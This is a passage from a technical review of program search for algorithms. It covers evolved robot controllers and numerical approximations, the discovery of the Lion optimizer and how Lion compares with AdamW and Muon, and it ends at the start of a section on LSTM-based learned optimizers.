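The most direct successor is AutoRobotics-Zero, which Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) used in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* to evolve programs that control a simulated four-legged robot. At a random moment in a ten-second run, all the motors in one leg fail, and the robot has to keep walking on the other three. No sensor signals the failure, and the program receives no labels or rewards while it runs, so it has to detect the change from how its actions affect the body. This is learning within a lifetime only in a loose sense, since the program adjusts its memory to one kind of failure and then starts afresh in the next run.

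Kelly and colleagues removed one of the old limits by letting a program contain up to six functions besides its main one. Evolution wrote these too, and they ran only if one number was smaller than another. Only searches that included them found a program that could cope with the loss of any leg, and it took 20 repeats to get a good one. That program has fewer than 40 lines and 608 parameters. It outperformed two kinds of neural network with at least four times as many parameters, neither of which learned to cope with more than one broken leg. With the front left leg broken, the evolved program kept the robot upright but struggled to move it forward. Limits on computing time also ended the networks' training at a million trials, so they may have had room to improve.

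Kelly and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism by reading the code. The program reduces all 37 sensor readings to a single number and compares it with two internal numbers that rise and fall in a steady rhythm. The comparison has four possible outcomes, which follow a regular pattern while the robot walks normally. A broken leg disrupts this pattern, and the researchers conjecture that the disruption triggers the change of gait.

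Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simpler problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart while the physics changes. The evolved programs were clearly better when the changes were sudden. When the changes were gradual, the best neural network did at least as well as the evolved programs on every task, and better on the one where the track tilts. The evolved program they analyse for gradual changes uses 11 variables, while the network has more than 4,500 parameters. The program is essentially an extended PID controller, a standard engineering method that responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

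### New results outside machine learning

Program search from simple operations eventually produced something new, though not a learning algorithm. In *AutoNumerics-Zero*, Real, Rossini and colleagues (2023) searched for programs that calculate functions such as the exponential using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Evolution again starts from empty programs, but it edits only their structure. A separate numerical method tunes each candidate's constants, so mutations don't have to find good ones by chance, as they did in AutoML-Zero.

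One program computes the exponential to 14 significant figures in ten operations. It is more than a million times as accurate as any previously known method of the same length, although mathematicians have worked on such approximations for centuries. Real and colleagues also proved bounds on the errors of their best programs. The programs did better partly because the search was for a fixed accuracy in the fewest operations, whereas traditional methods are designed to produce formulas that can reach any accuracy with enough terms.

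Search is also much easier on this task than on learning. A computer can check an approximation against known correct values, without noise from random starting weights or small samples. The search tests candidates on the function they are meant to compute, so there is little of the gap between proxy task and real task that was a problem for AutoML-Zero.

*RL4RLA* (2026), a system for discovering linear algebra algorithms, applies some of the same lessons. It has a library of 17 operations, deletes instructions whose results are overwritten before use, and treats programs that are identical after this cleaning as one. It searches a graph of partial programs instead of using evolution. Its operations, such as matrix products, were chosen to suit the field's classical algorithms, so it starts much closer to its goal than AutoML-Zero did.

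## How did program search find the Lion optimizer?

AutoML-Zero had to discover gradient descent before it could refine it. Three years later, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) supplied the gradients, started from AdamW and searched only for an optimizer. The team, from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, again included Real and Liang, and it kept regularized evolution and programs made of simple instructions. They wanted a rule that would help train networks of the size people actually use, and the search found Lion, short for EvoLved Sign Momentum.

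### An earlier search with fixed ingredients

Before Lion, Bello, Zoph and colleagues at Google had searched for optimizers in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained a neural network, the controller, to write update rules as short formulas. The controller picks two inputs, applies a simple function such as a square root to each, and combines the results, for instance by multiplying them. It can use the outcome as an input in another round, for up to four rounds. The finished formula is used to train a small image network for five passes through the data, and that network's accuracy is the controller's reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller so that it writes high-scoring formulas more often. With 100 processors, a search usually converged within a day.

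The controller could choose from ingredients that included the gradient $g$, its running average $m$, the signs of both, running averages of $g^2$ and $g^3$, and even the complete steps of Adam and its forerunner RMSProp. Each search used a subset of these ingredients, which left between $10^6$ and $10^{11}$ possible formulas.

PowerSign, one of the two families of rules that Bello and colleagues singled out, multiplies the gradient by $e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}$. If the new gradient $g$ points the same way as the average $m$, the step is multiplied by 2.72, and if they disagree, by 0.37. PowerSign improved a translation system and an image classifier that people had tuned for other optimizers, but it did worse than Adam on a language modelling task. Chen and colleagues later used it to train a small vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as current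 language models. The model reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when trained with AdamW.

Chen and colleagues blame such results on the fixed ingredients. The running averages had preset constants, 0.9 for $m$ and 0.999 for the others, and no formula could change how the computer maintained them. The controller could find new ways to use the momentum but could not change how far back the momentum reached, which turned out to matter for Lion.

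### What the program receives and returns

In the 2023 search, every candidate is a program that runs once per training step. It receives the network's weights $w$, the gradient $g$, a learning rate $r$ from a preset schedule, and two memory variables, $m$ and $v$, which start at zero. It returns a weight update and new values for $m$ and $v$. Fixed code computes the gradient by backpropagation before the program runs and subtracts the update from the weights afterwards.

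AdamW also needs two memories, so no program in this space can take up more memory than AdamW does. This limit is useful in practice because each memory takes up about 4 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models. Unlike Bello and colleagues, Chen and colleagues let the program store anything in these memories.

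A program can have any number of statements, each of which applies one of 45 functions to variables or constants (the paper's appendix lists only 43). Most are ordinary mathematical functions, such as the sine, the square root and the sign. A few come straight from existing optimizers. The most useful of these is linear interpolation:

$$\text{interp}(x, y, a) = (1-a)\,x + a\,y$$

With this function, a single statement can maintain a running average: $\text{interp}(g, m, 0.9)$ is Adam's average of recent gradients. AdamW then takes just nine statements, if one leaves out the correction for the first steps and the tiny constant $\epsilon$:

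| Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $s \leftarrow g^2$ | squared gradient |
| $m \leftarrow \text{interp}(g, m, 0.9)$ | average gradient |
| $v \leftarrow \text{interp}(s, v, 0.999)$ | average squared gradient |
| $q \leftarrow \sqrt{v}$ | typical gradient size |
| $u \leftarrow m / q$ | scaled step |
| $d \leftarrow 0.01\, w$ | weight decay |
| $u \leftarrow u + d$ | step with weight decay |
| $r \leftarrow 0.001\, r$ | learning rate |
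| $u \leftarrow r\, u$ | final change to the weights |

Chen and colleagues also tried loops, conditions and functions written by the search itself, but dropped them because they brought no improvement.

Each mutation inserts a statement, deletes one, or changes one argument, which may be a constant. AutoML-Zero's mutations are similar, but they can also replace a whole function at once.

### Why random sampling failed

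To gauge how rare good optimizers are, Chen and colleagues scored more than two million random programs on a task that needs little compute. The best was still clearly worse than AdamW. With no successes in two million random samples, the share of acceptable programs is very probably below 1.5 in a million, but it could be far lower. They estimate the number of programs of length $l$ as $n_f^{\,l}\, n_v^{\,n_a l}$, where $n_f$ is the number of functions, $n_v$ the number of variables and $n_a$ the average number of arguments. For nine statements, with ten variables and two arguments each, this gives about $10^{33}$ programs before counting the choice of constants, so two million samples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

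Chen and colleagues warm-started the search by filling the initial population of 1,000 programs with AdamW. Selection pressure was weaker than in AutoML-Zero because each parent had to beat only one randomly drawn program instead of nine.

Because the search started from AdamW, it might only have been adjusting AdamW's constants. Chen and colleagues checked this by running an evolutionary search that could change only the constants, with four times as much computation as the full search. The full search still did significantly better, so changing the formula brought gains that tuning didn't, at least on these tasks. It also beat a random search given four times as much computation.

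Separate runs reached very different scores, so Chen and colleagues ran five searches in parallel, each starting from AdamW, and then started another round from the best program found so far. The first round stopped improving after about 300,000 programs, and the second round improved on its result.

### Checking programs without running them

AutoML-Zero could score thousands of programs per second on a single processor core. In the search that found Lion, each evaluation took up to 20 minutes on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks, which is more than a million times as long. Most mutations lead to wasted evaluations, so Chen and colleagues passed each program through what they call abstract execution. The computer goes through the statements in order but replaces the actual numbers with simple labels, which takes almost no computation. This has three purposes.

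When the labels give each variable's type and shape, the computer can detect invalid statements, such as one that passes an array to a function that requires a single number. It then mutates the parent again until it gets a valid program. In early trials without this filter, the search produced so many invalid programs that it made no progress. The filter still misses some errors that depend on the actual numbers, such as division by zero.

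To detect duplicates, the search uses identification numbers as labels. Each input and function has one, and the computer combines them statement by statement into a single number for the whole program. The search looks this number up in a table of earlier scores, as AutoML-Zero did with its fingerprints. Unlike AutoML-Zero or the method in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, it doesn't have to run a candidate on examples first. However, it recognises programs as duplicates only if they perform the same operations, so it would treat $m \times m$ and $\text{square}(m)$ as different, although they always give the same result.

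The labels can also record which statements each variable depends on. Any statement that none of the three outputs depends on is redundant, and the computer can skip it. Towards the end of the runs, about 70% of statements were redundant, so skipping them cut programs to about a third of their length.

The search leaves redundant statements in its programs because each mutation changes only one statement, while a useful change may require several. A new statement that nothing uses yet does no harm, and a later mutation can connect it to the rest of the program.

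This accumulation of redundant statements probably explains many of the duplicates, since altering one usually doesn't change what the program does. In five runs, about 89% of candidates matched an entry in the table. A run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to evaluate only 20,000 to 30,000.

### Small tasks standing in for large ones

The search tested each candidate optimizer on small proxy tasks. For images, the candidate trained a three-layer vision transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, with the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For text, it trained a two-layer language model with a vocabulary of 3,000 word pieces on passages 32 pieces long. The score was the network's performance on examples it hadn't seen in training.

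The target tasks were more than $10^4$ times larger than the proxy tasks. Some required days of training on 512 newer TPUs. Two days on 512 chips is over 70,000 times the chip time of a 20-minute proxy run, even ignoring the difference in chip speed.

Chen and colleagues checked how well the discovered programs generalized by testing the best ones on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At first, scores on both tasks rose together. Then the score on the larger task began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. This is meta-overfitting, in which the search finds programs that exploit peculiarities of the small task. It began 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another.

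Of 50 runs, about half began to meta-overfit early, and the rest did so at various much later points. Runs that began to meta-overfit later tended to produce better optimizers for the larger task. Chen and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. The 50 runs also suggest how much experimentation lay behind the final result. Chen and colleagues say the search took about 3,000 TPU days, but 50 runs of the usual size would take about 15,000.

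The researchers then chose among the discovered programs by funnel selection. Programs that did well on the proxy had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger, and only those that succeeded moved on to a task a hundred times larger. Most programs fail early, so few reach the tests that need the most compute. The funnel acts as a second search, in which people set the tasks and the standard for passing.

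The search also found other optimizers worth keeping, but Chen and colleagues picked Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its scores. As in AutoML-Zero, the search found different rules when the tasks changed. With less training data in the proxy task, it was more likely to find rules that Chen and colleagues describe as having better regularization, meaning that they do more to keep a network from memorizing its examples. One of these rules multiplies the weight decay by the dot product of the gradient and the weights, which is positive when shrinking all the weights slightly would lower the loss on the current batch and negative when enlarging them would. The rule therefore shrinks the weights in the first case and enlarges them in the second, whereas ordinary decay always shrinks them. Shorter searches tended to find simple variants of AdamW, including close relatives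 of two already published optimizers.

### From 21 statements to Lion

The raw program that became Lion has 21 statements. Eight have no effect on its outputs, such as one that subtracts $v$ from itself and one that takes the tangent of a constant. Abstract execution identified these automatically. Chen and colleagues print the rest in a slightly rearranged form with 12 statements:

| Statement | What became of it |
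|---|---|
| $g \leftarrow \text{clip}(g, r)$ | removed after a test |
| $g \leftarrow \arcsin(g)$ | removed after a test |
| $m \leftarrow \text{interp}(g, v, 0.899)$ | kept |
| $s \leftarrow m \times m$ | part of the sign function |
| $v \leftarrow \text{interp}(g, m, 1.109)$ | merged with the other interpolation |
| $q \leftarrow \sqrt{s}$ | part of the sign function |
| $u \leftarrow m / q$ | part of the sign function |
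| $d \leftarrow 0.4602\, w$ | kept, with an adjustable constant |
| $u \leftarrow u + d$ | kept |
| $r \leftarrow 0.0002\, r$ | replaced by an adjustable learning rate |
| $m \leftarrow \cosh(u)$ | removed as useless |
| $u \leftarrow r\, u$ | kept |

The clip function scales the whole gradient down if its length exceeds a limit, here the learning rate from the schedule. The arcsine hardly changes small numbers (the arcsine of 0.02 is 0.0200013). Both operations can change the result, but Chen and colleagues saw no loss of quality when they removed them.

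The hyperbolic cosine statement is useless for a different reason. It writes to $m$, which the program returns, so abstract execution has to keep it. But at the next step the program overwrites $m$ before using it, so you can only see that the statement does nothing by looking at two successive steps.

Three other statements amount to one simple function. Squaring a number and taking the square root gives its size without its sign, so

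$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m \times m}} = \frac{m}{|m|} = \text{sign}(m)$$

Dividing a number by the square root of its square gives +1 if the number is positive and –1 if it is negative. The search could have used the sign function directly, since it was one of the 45 available functions. The division looks like a remnant of AdamW, which also divides $m$ by the square root of a squared quantity.

The two interpolations take some algebra. Call their constants $a$ and $b$. The first computes $m = (1-a)\,g + a\,v$, and the second uses this to update $v$:

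$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,g + b\,m = (1-ab)\,g + ab\,v$$

The two interpolations together are equivalent to one running average with the constant $ab$. Because $b$ is greater than 1, the second interpolation removes most of the new gradient that the first added. The program doesn't use the old $m$ again after the first interpolation, so Lion stores only one running average and needs half the optimizer memory of AdamW.

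The constants in the 12-statement version, 0.899 and 1.109, multiply to about 0.997. In the raw program they have more digits (0.8999999 and 1.1091330), and the product is about 0.998. Chen and colleagues round them to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives the published 0.99. A running average with constant $\beta$ covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, so the rounding shortened the average from about 560 steps to 100. For language models, they later chose 0.98, or 50 steps. They describe their default constants as discoveries of the search, which is true of 0.9 but only loosely true of 0.99.

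People therefore did much of the final work. They decided which removals had too little effect to matter, recognised the sign function, merged the interpolations and rounded the result. Chen and colleagues note that evolution could handle the removals with insertions switched off, but they list the need for manual simplification as a limitation of their method.

### One step of Lion

With $\theta_t$ for the parameters, $m_t$ for the momentum after step $t$ and $c_t$ for a temporary mixture, the finished rule is

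$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\, \theta_t\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

where $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ by default. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by exactly the learning rate $\eta$, up or down. (In the rare case that $c_t$ is exactly zero, it stays put.)

Suppose a parameter has a momentum of $-0.001$ and its new gradient is 0.02. The mixture is $0.9 \times (-0.001) + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0011$. Its sign is +1, so the parameter goes down by $\eta$. The new momentum is $0.99 \times (-0.001) + 0.01 \times 0.02 = -0.00079$, which is still negative.

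The direction of the step therefore responds to a new gradient faster than the momentum does. An opposing gradient reverses the step if it is more than nine times as large as the momentum, but it must be more than 99 times as large to reverse the momentum itself. If the gradient in the example stays at 0.02, the momentum turns positive only at the fifth step, so a rule that used the sign of this momentum would first move the parameter the wrong way four times.

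### How close people had come

In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) had already studied a rule of that kind, which moves each parameter by the sign of its gradient, and a variant called Signum that uses the sign of the momentum. They mainly wanted to reduce communication when many machines train one network together. Each machine normally sends a coordinator a 32-bit number for every parameter. With signSGD, it sends one bit per parameter, and the coordinator returns the majority vote, also as one bit.

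Bernstein and colleagues trace sign-based training to Rprop, from 1993, and point out that Adam belongs to the same family. Without its two running averages, Adam's step becomes $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, the sign of the gradient. In their experiments Signum did about as well as Adam, but its accuracy on ImageNet was roughly two percentage points below that of well-tuned gradient descent.

When $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the mixture and the new momentum are the same, so Lion becomes Signum, a rule published five years before Lion, with weight decay added. Chen and colleagues tested this case on the small vision transformer mentioned above. With both constants at 0.9 or both at 0.99, accuracy was 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%. With two different constants, it was 79.5%.

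AdamW was close as well. In the language of the search, four mutations suffice to turn the nine statements above into Lion's formula, with $\beta_2 = 0.999$:

| Mutation | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| insert $p \leftarrow m \times m$ after the statement for $m$ | none, because nothing uses $p$ yet |
| change $\sqrt{v}$ to $\sqrt{p}$ | the step becomes the sign of the momentum, as in Signum |
| change $\text{interp}(s, v, 0.999)$ to $\text{interp}(g, v, 0.999)$ | none, because the step no longer uses $v$ |
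| change $\text{interp}(g, m, 0.9)$ to $\text{interp}(g, v, 0.9)$ | the step becomes the sign of Lion's mixture |

Two of the four mutations have no immediate effect, which shows how idle statements can prepare for a larger change. The actual search evidently took a less direct route, since its program contains the odd pair of interpolations. It also had to adjust the constants. Steps of uniform size are larger overall than Adam's, and the raw program has a learning rate about five times smaller than the initial AdamW and a weight decay constant 46 times larger. The second mutation in the four-mutation route produces Signum, which did worse than AdamW on the vision transformer. If Signum also did worse on the proxy tasks, its descendants would have had to acquire the other two changes before selection eliminated them.

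Even so, a distance of a few mutations helps explain why about 20,000 to 30,000 evaluations per run were enough when two million random programs had failed. It also fits a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They modelled the search space on popular optimizers, so the search tends to find similar ones, and the space lacks the functions needed for advanced methods that use the curvature of the loss.

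Mathematicians began to explain Lion only after the search had produced it. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) analyses a wider family of rules, Lion-$\mathcal{K}$, in which other functions can replace the sign. It treats the extra weight on the newest gradient as a form of Nesterov momentum, a variant of standard momentum. According to *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024), Lion with weight decay minimizes the loss subject to the constraint that every weight ends up between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. Once a weight exceeds $1/\lambda$, the decay term $\lambda\theta$ exceeds 1 and outweighs the sign, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient. With the raw program's constant, $\lambda = 0.46$, the limit is about 2.17.

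## Did Lion prove better than optimizers designed by people?

The first tests of Lion came from the team that had found it. Chen and colleagues used it to train image classifiers, image generators and language models. They usually compared it with AdamW, or with Adafactor, a relative that stores less, where memory was short. Lion won most of the comparisons, by margins that depended heavily on the conditions:

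| Task | Rival | Rival's result | Lion's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | AdamW | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| the same with strong augmentation | AdamW | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet, convolutional network (ResNet-50) | AdamW | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot, by an image-text model (BASIC-L) | Adafactor | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| image generation at 256 × 256 pixels (error score, lower is better) | AdamW | 4.7 | 4.1 |

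The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 2% on ImageNet, which is the result in the first row. Augmentation, which randomly distorts and blends the training images, cut that gain to a third of its size. It also raised AdamW's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than twice what Lion had added. Chen and colleagues suspect that taking the sign adds noise to the steps, which keeps the network from memorizing its training examples. Without augmentation, the transformer trained with Lion did worse on its training images than the one trained with AdamW, but better on new ones. If they are right, Lion helps less with augmentation because augmentation already prevents much of the memorization.

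The abstract also claims up to five times less pre-training compute on JFT, Google's private image collection, but that figure compares models of different sizes. A transformer with 305 million parameters trained with Lion matched one with 633 million trained with AdamW. It needed a third of the compute to match the larger model's score on ImageNet, and a fifth to match its score on ImageNet with revised labels. A smaller model needs less compute per image, so the figure doesn't mean that Lion trains the same model five times faster. The smaller transformer did better after one million steps with Lion than after four million with AdamW, although another team did the AdamW run.

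The results for language were mixed. On two small text collections, Lion matched AdamW's performance up to twice as fast. Chen and colleagues then compared Lion with Adafactor on three models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens (word pieces) from a much larger collection. They saw no difference throughout training in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on benchmark questions, but the team considers perplexity arguably more reliable.

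### Memory and batch size

Ranganath counts up to 16 bytes per parameter for training with AdamW, including eight for the two running averages. Lion keeps only one of these averages, so it saves about a quarter of the total, and a smaller share once the network's activations are included. Chen and colleagues report a larger difference. The transformer from the first row fitted on 8 chips with Lion but needed at least 16 with AdamW. That model has 87 million parameters, so the second average takes up at most 0.35 gigabytes, and the AdamW run presumably only just failed to fit on 8 chips.

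Lion's steps also ran 2% to 15% faster than those of AdamW and Adafactor, depending on the task and hardware.

Batch size matters more for Lion than for AdamW. In a small batch, noise can easily flip the sign of a gradient close to zero. AdamW then usually takes a small step, while Lion moves the parameter by the full learning rate in a random direction. The best batch size for the vision transformer was 256 images with AdamW and 4,096 with Lion. With 32,000 images per batch, Lion led by 2.5 points, but Chen and colleagues warn that it is likely to do no better than AdamW with batches smaller than 64.

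### How unequal tuning inflates a speed-up

Every optimizer has settings that people must choose, most importantly the learning rate. Suppose AdamW needs 10 billion tokens to reach a certain loss with a learning rate copied from an old recipe, but 5 billion with the best learning rate. A team invents a new optimizer, tunes it carefully, and finds that it also needs 5 billion. If the team compares it with AdamW at the copied learning rate, it will report a twofold speed-up that comes entirely from tuning.

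Something close to this happened. Several papers on new optimizers had used a recipe from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, as their AdamW baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the recipe's learning rate made training a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. Many of the published speed-ups over AdamW were also about twofold.

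Giving both optimizers identical settings is not fair either, because the strength of weight decay depends on the product $\eta\lambda$ of the learning rate and the decay constant. In Chen and colleagues' three examples, Lion's $\eta$ is ten times smaller than the other optimizer's and its $\lambda$ is ten times larger, so the product stays the same. Giving Lion the smaller learning rate but AdamW's decay constant would cut its weight decay to a tenth. Wen and colleagues found the best decay constant to be about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

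Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because one that leads halfway through can finish behind. The learning rate usually shrinks in the last phase of training, and the loss curves of different optimizers may cross during this phase, sometimes more than once.

### Lion against a well-tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers on language models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, which by rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that noticeably lowered the final loss, and repeated this until no change helped. For the larger combinations of model and data, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale, which for Lion were the learning rate and $\beta_2$. To measure each optimizer's speed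 relative to AdamW, they worked out how much text AdamW would need to reach the same final loss and divided that by the amount the optimizer had used.

By this measure Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW, and in some settings a little faster. Its disadvantage grew with the size of the model. Wen and colleagues left Lion out of their largest runs, which used models with 1.2 billion parameters, so their data on it end at 520 million.

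A second large benchmark led to a similar conclusion with different methods. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 language models, using about 30,000 hours of GPU time. On models with 124 million parameters, Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens. With batches of 262,000 tokens it was competitive with AdamW, and it overtook AdamW when the learning rate rose to its peak over 8,000 or more steps instead of the usual 2,000. On models with 720 million parameters, it fell behind even with batches of about a million tokens.

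Semenov and colleagues also cast doubt on the claim that Lion is easier to tune. Chen and colleagues had found Lion less sensitive than AdamW to the choice of learning rate and weight decay when training a vision transformer. But in the language benchmark, AdamW's best settings carried over when the model grew from 124 to 210 million parameters, while Lion's learning rate had to be halved.

These results contradict the original paper less than they may seem to, because it also reported no gain in perplexity for its large language models. That comparison was with Adafactor and used batches of three million tokens. Neither benchmark includes images, so neither tests Lion's largest reported gains.

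### Muon, a later rival designed by people

The optimizers that did best in the tests by Wen and colleagues treat each layer's weights as a matrix. AdamW and Lion look at every weight separately. The best known of the matrix methods is Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like Lion, it keeps one running average of the gradients and mixes in some extra weight on the newest one. The difference lies in what it does with the mixture. Take a small example:

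$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the input $(1, 1)$ by $M$ gives $(4, 4)$, and multiplying $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, -2)$. So $M$ stretches one direction by 4 and the other by 2. These stretch factors are its singular values. Lion replaces every entry with its sign, which gives a matrix of ones. That matrix stretches $(1, 1)$ by 2 and sends $(1, -1)$ to zero, so Lion's step doesn't change how the layer responds to the second direction. Muon orthogonalizes $M$, which means it keeps the directions and sets all the stretch factors to 1. The result here is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which affects both directions equally.

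Computing the singular values exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first scales the matrix down so that no stretch factor exceeds 1. Then it repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes each factor $s$ towards 1. The simplest such polynomial is

$$s \leftarrow 1.5\,s - 0.5\,s^3$$

A value that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four rounds. Muon's polynomial also has a fifth-power term, and five rounds are standard, according to *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026). AdamW still updates the parameters that don't suit this method, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors.

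In tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon and the other matrix methods beat AdamW, Lion and every other weight-by-weight method at all three smaller model sizes. Their speed-up over AdamW was at most 1.4 times and fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, with no improvement on benchmark questions. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Semenov and colleagues ranked two other methods above Muon, a disagreement that Wen and colleagues attribute largely to batch sizes and learning rates.

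Later evidence at large scale favours Muon more than that prediction did. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP, another matrix method, consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 language model with a variant of Muon.

Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on how the two are compared. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested both on small language and image models. Muon won all 20 paired comparisons when both saw the same amount of data. When compared by training time, AdamW was ahead on language, because the standard Muon code spent over half of that time on its own calculations. Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's when the experimenters picked settings at random from a prepared list.

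Lion is missing from most of these 2026 comparisons, and its memory saving no longer distinguishes it. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) lists Muon with half of AdamW's optimizer memory and a lower loss at 124, 350 and 760 million parameters. Lion's remaining advantage over Muon is that each step takes much less computation.

### A theory after the fact

When the search ended, people could read Lion's few lines of code, but nobody could say what problem they solved. Chen, Liu and colleagues, a separate group at the University of Texas at Austin, gave an answer in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*. The paper describes Lion as a mixture of known ingredients that fitted no existing category of optimizer with a theory behind it, and identifies the problem as the constrained one already mentioned, in which every weight stays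 between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

One can see why from the points where Lion stops. A weight stops moving when the sign term and the decay term cancel, so that $\text{sign}(c) = -\lambda\theta$. If the gradient for that weight isn't zero, the sign is +1 or –1, so the weight must be at $-1/\lambda$ or $1/\lambda$, and the loss would keep falling if the weight moved past that limit. A weight can stop inside the limits only if its gradient is zero. Any minimum of the loss within these limits has the same two properties.

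Resting points alone don't prove that Lion ever reaches one, since it might circle them forever. The proof therefore uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only decrease. For Lion, the general formula in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* reduces to

$$H = F(\theta) + c \sum_i \big(|m_i| - \lambda\, m_i\, \theta_i\big)$$

as long as all weights are within the limits. Here $F$ is the loss, $c$ is now a positive constant, and $m_i$ is a running average of the downhill direction for weight $i$. No term in the sum can be negative. The loss may rise for a while as the momentum carries the weights uphill, but then the sum falls by more. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves in much the same way, gaining height now and then while its total energy declines. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so it describes an idealized Lion.

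How much the limit matters depends on $\lambda$. When Chen and colleagues at Google trained the vision transformer with strong augmentation, they set $\lambda$ to 10, which puts the limit at 0.1. For the language model with 7.5 billion parameters, they set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which puts the limit at 100. That run took about 100,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so the sign term could not have moved any weight by more than about 10, and the limit can't have influenced the result.

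The theory therefore explains where Lion would settle if training went on long enough. It doesn't predict how fast Lion gets there or how well the network will do on new data, which are what the benchmarks measure. The theory may be more useful for helping to explain Muon, an optimizer that people designed. The Texas group's analysis also covers the wider Lion-$\mathcal{K}$ family, and *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon belongs to it. With weight decay, Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, whereas Lion limits the largest single weight.

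### What others have built on Lion

OLion (Wang, Shen and Zhang, 2026), short for Orthogonal Lion, combines Lion and Muon. It starts with Lion's mixture of momentum and new gradient, orthogonalizes it as Muon does, and then takes the sign of every entry. The resulting step is meant to treat the directions of a matrix roughly alike and move every weight by the same amount. Both properties can hold exactly only for special matrices, so OLion approximates them. Wang and colleagues report that OLion matches or beats AdamW and Muon on language and image models under comparable tuning, uses no more optimizer memory than Lion, and copes better than Muon with fine-tuning models trained with AdamW. The inventors ran these tests themselves, as Lion's inventors did in 2023. Another descendant of Lion, RLion, replaces the abrupt sign function with a smooth one to make training more stable.

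Lion's practical use is harder to trace. Chen and colleagues mention that Google deployed it in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads. For large language models, Ranganath still treats AdamW as the reference optimizer in a 2026 survey.

### New, short and useful, but not the best

Lion combined known parts in a way that nobody had published, and it fits on three lines. On language models of moderate size, it roughly matches a well-tuned AdamW with half the optimizer memory. The search succeeded in finding a rule of this kind, but it did not find the best optimizer, since Muon trains language models on less data and saves as much memory. Whether good optimizers are rare therefore depends on whether the standard is Lion or Muon.

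Muon is a demanding standard, however, because it is one of the few human-designed optimizers, out of many proposed, that have held up. Lion did respectably compared with the typical human proposal. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers whose inventors claimed speed-ups over AdamW of 1.4 to 3 times. They tested five of these, and none exceeded 1.4 times. One of the five, Sophia, had a claimed speed-up of two times but gave no significant speed-up on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

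More searching in the same space might not have closed the gap to Muon, because the space could not express methods such as Shampoo, a human-designed optimizer published in 2018. Wen and colleagues place Shampoo near the start of the line of work that led to Muon.

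## What is gained and lost when the optimizer is a trained neural network?

The search that found Lion could only combine operations from a fixed list. An optimizer that is itself a neural network can approximate a much wider range of formulas, and meta-training can improve it gradually. But people can't read the rule it learns, and it is hard to know how it will behave on unfamiliar tasks.

### A recurrent network in place of a formula

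Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used an LSTM as the optimizer. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and can therefore respond to past gradients, as momentum does. At each step it receives the gradient $g_t$ and its memory $h_t$, and it returns a parameter change $u_t$ and a new memory:

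$$(u_t, h_{t+1}) = m(g_t, h_t; \phi), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the LSTM's own weights. Meta-training adjusts them, and they stay fixed when the optimizer is put to use.

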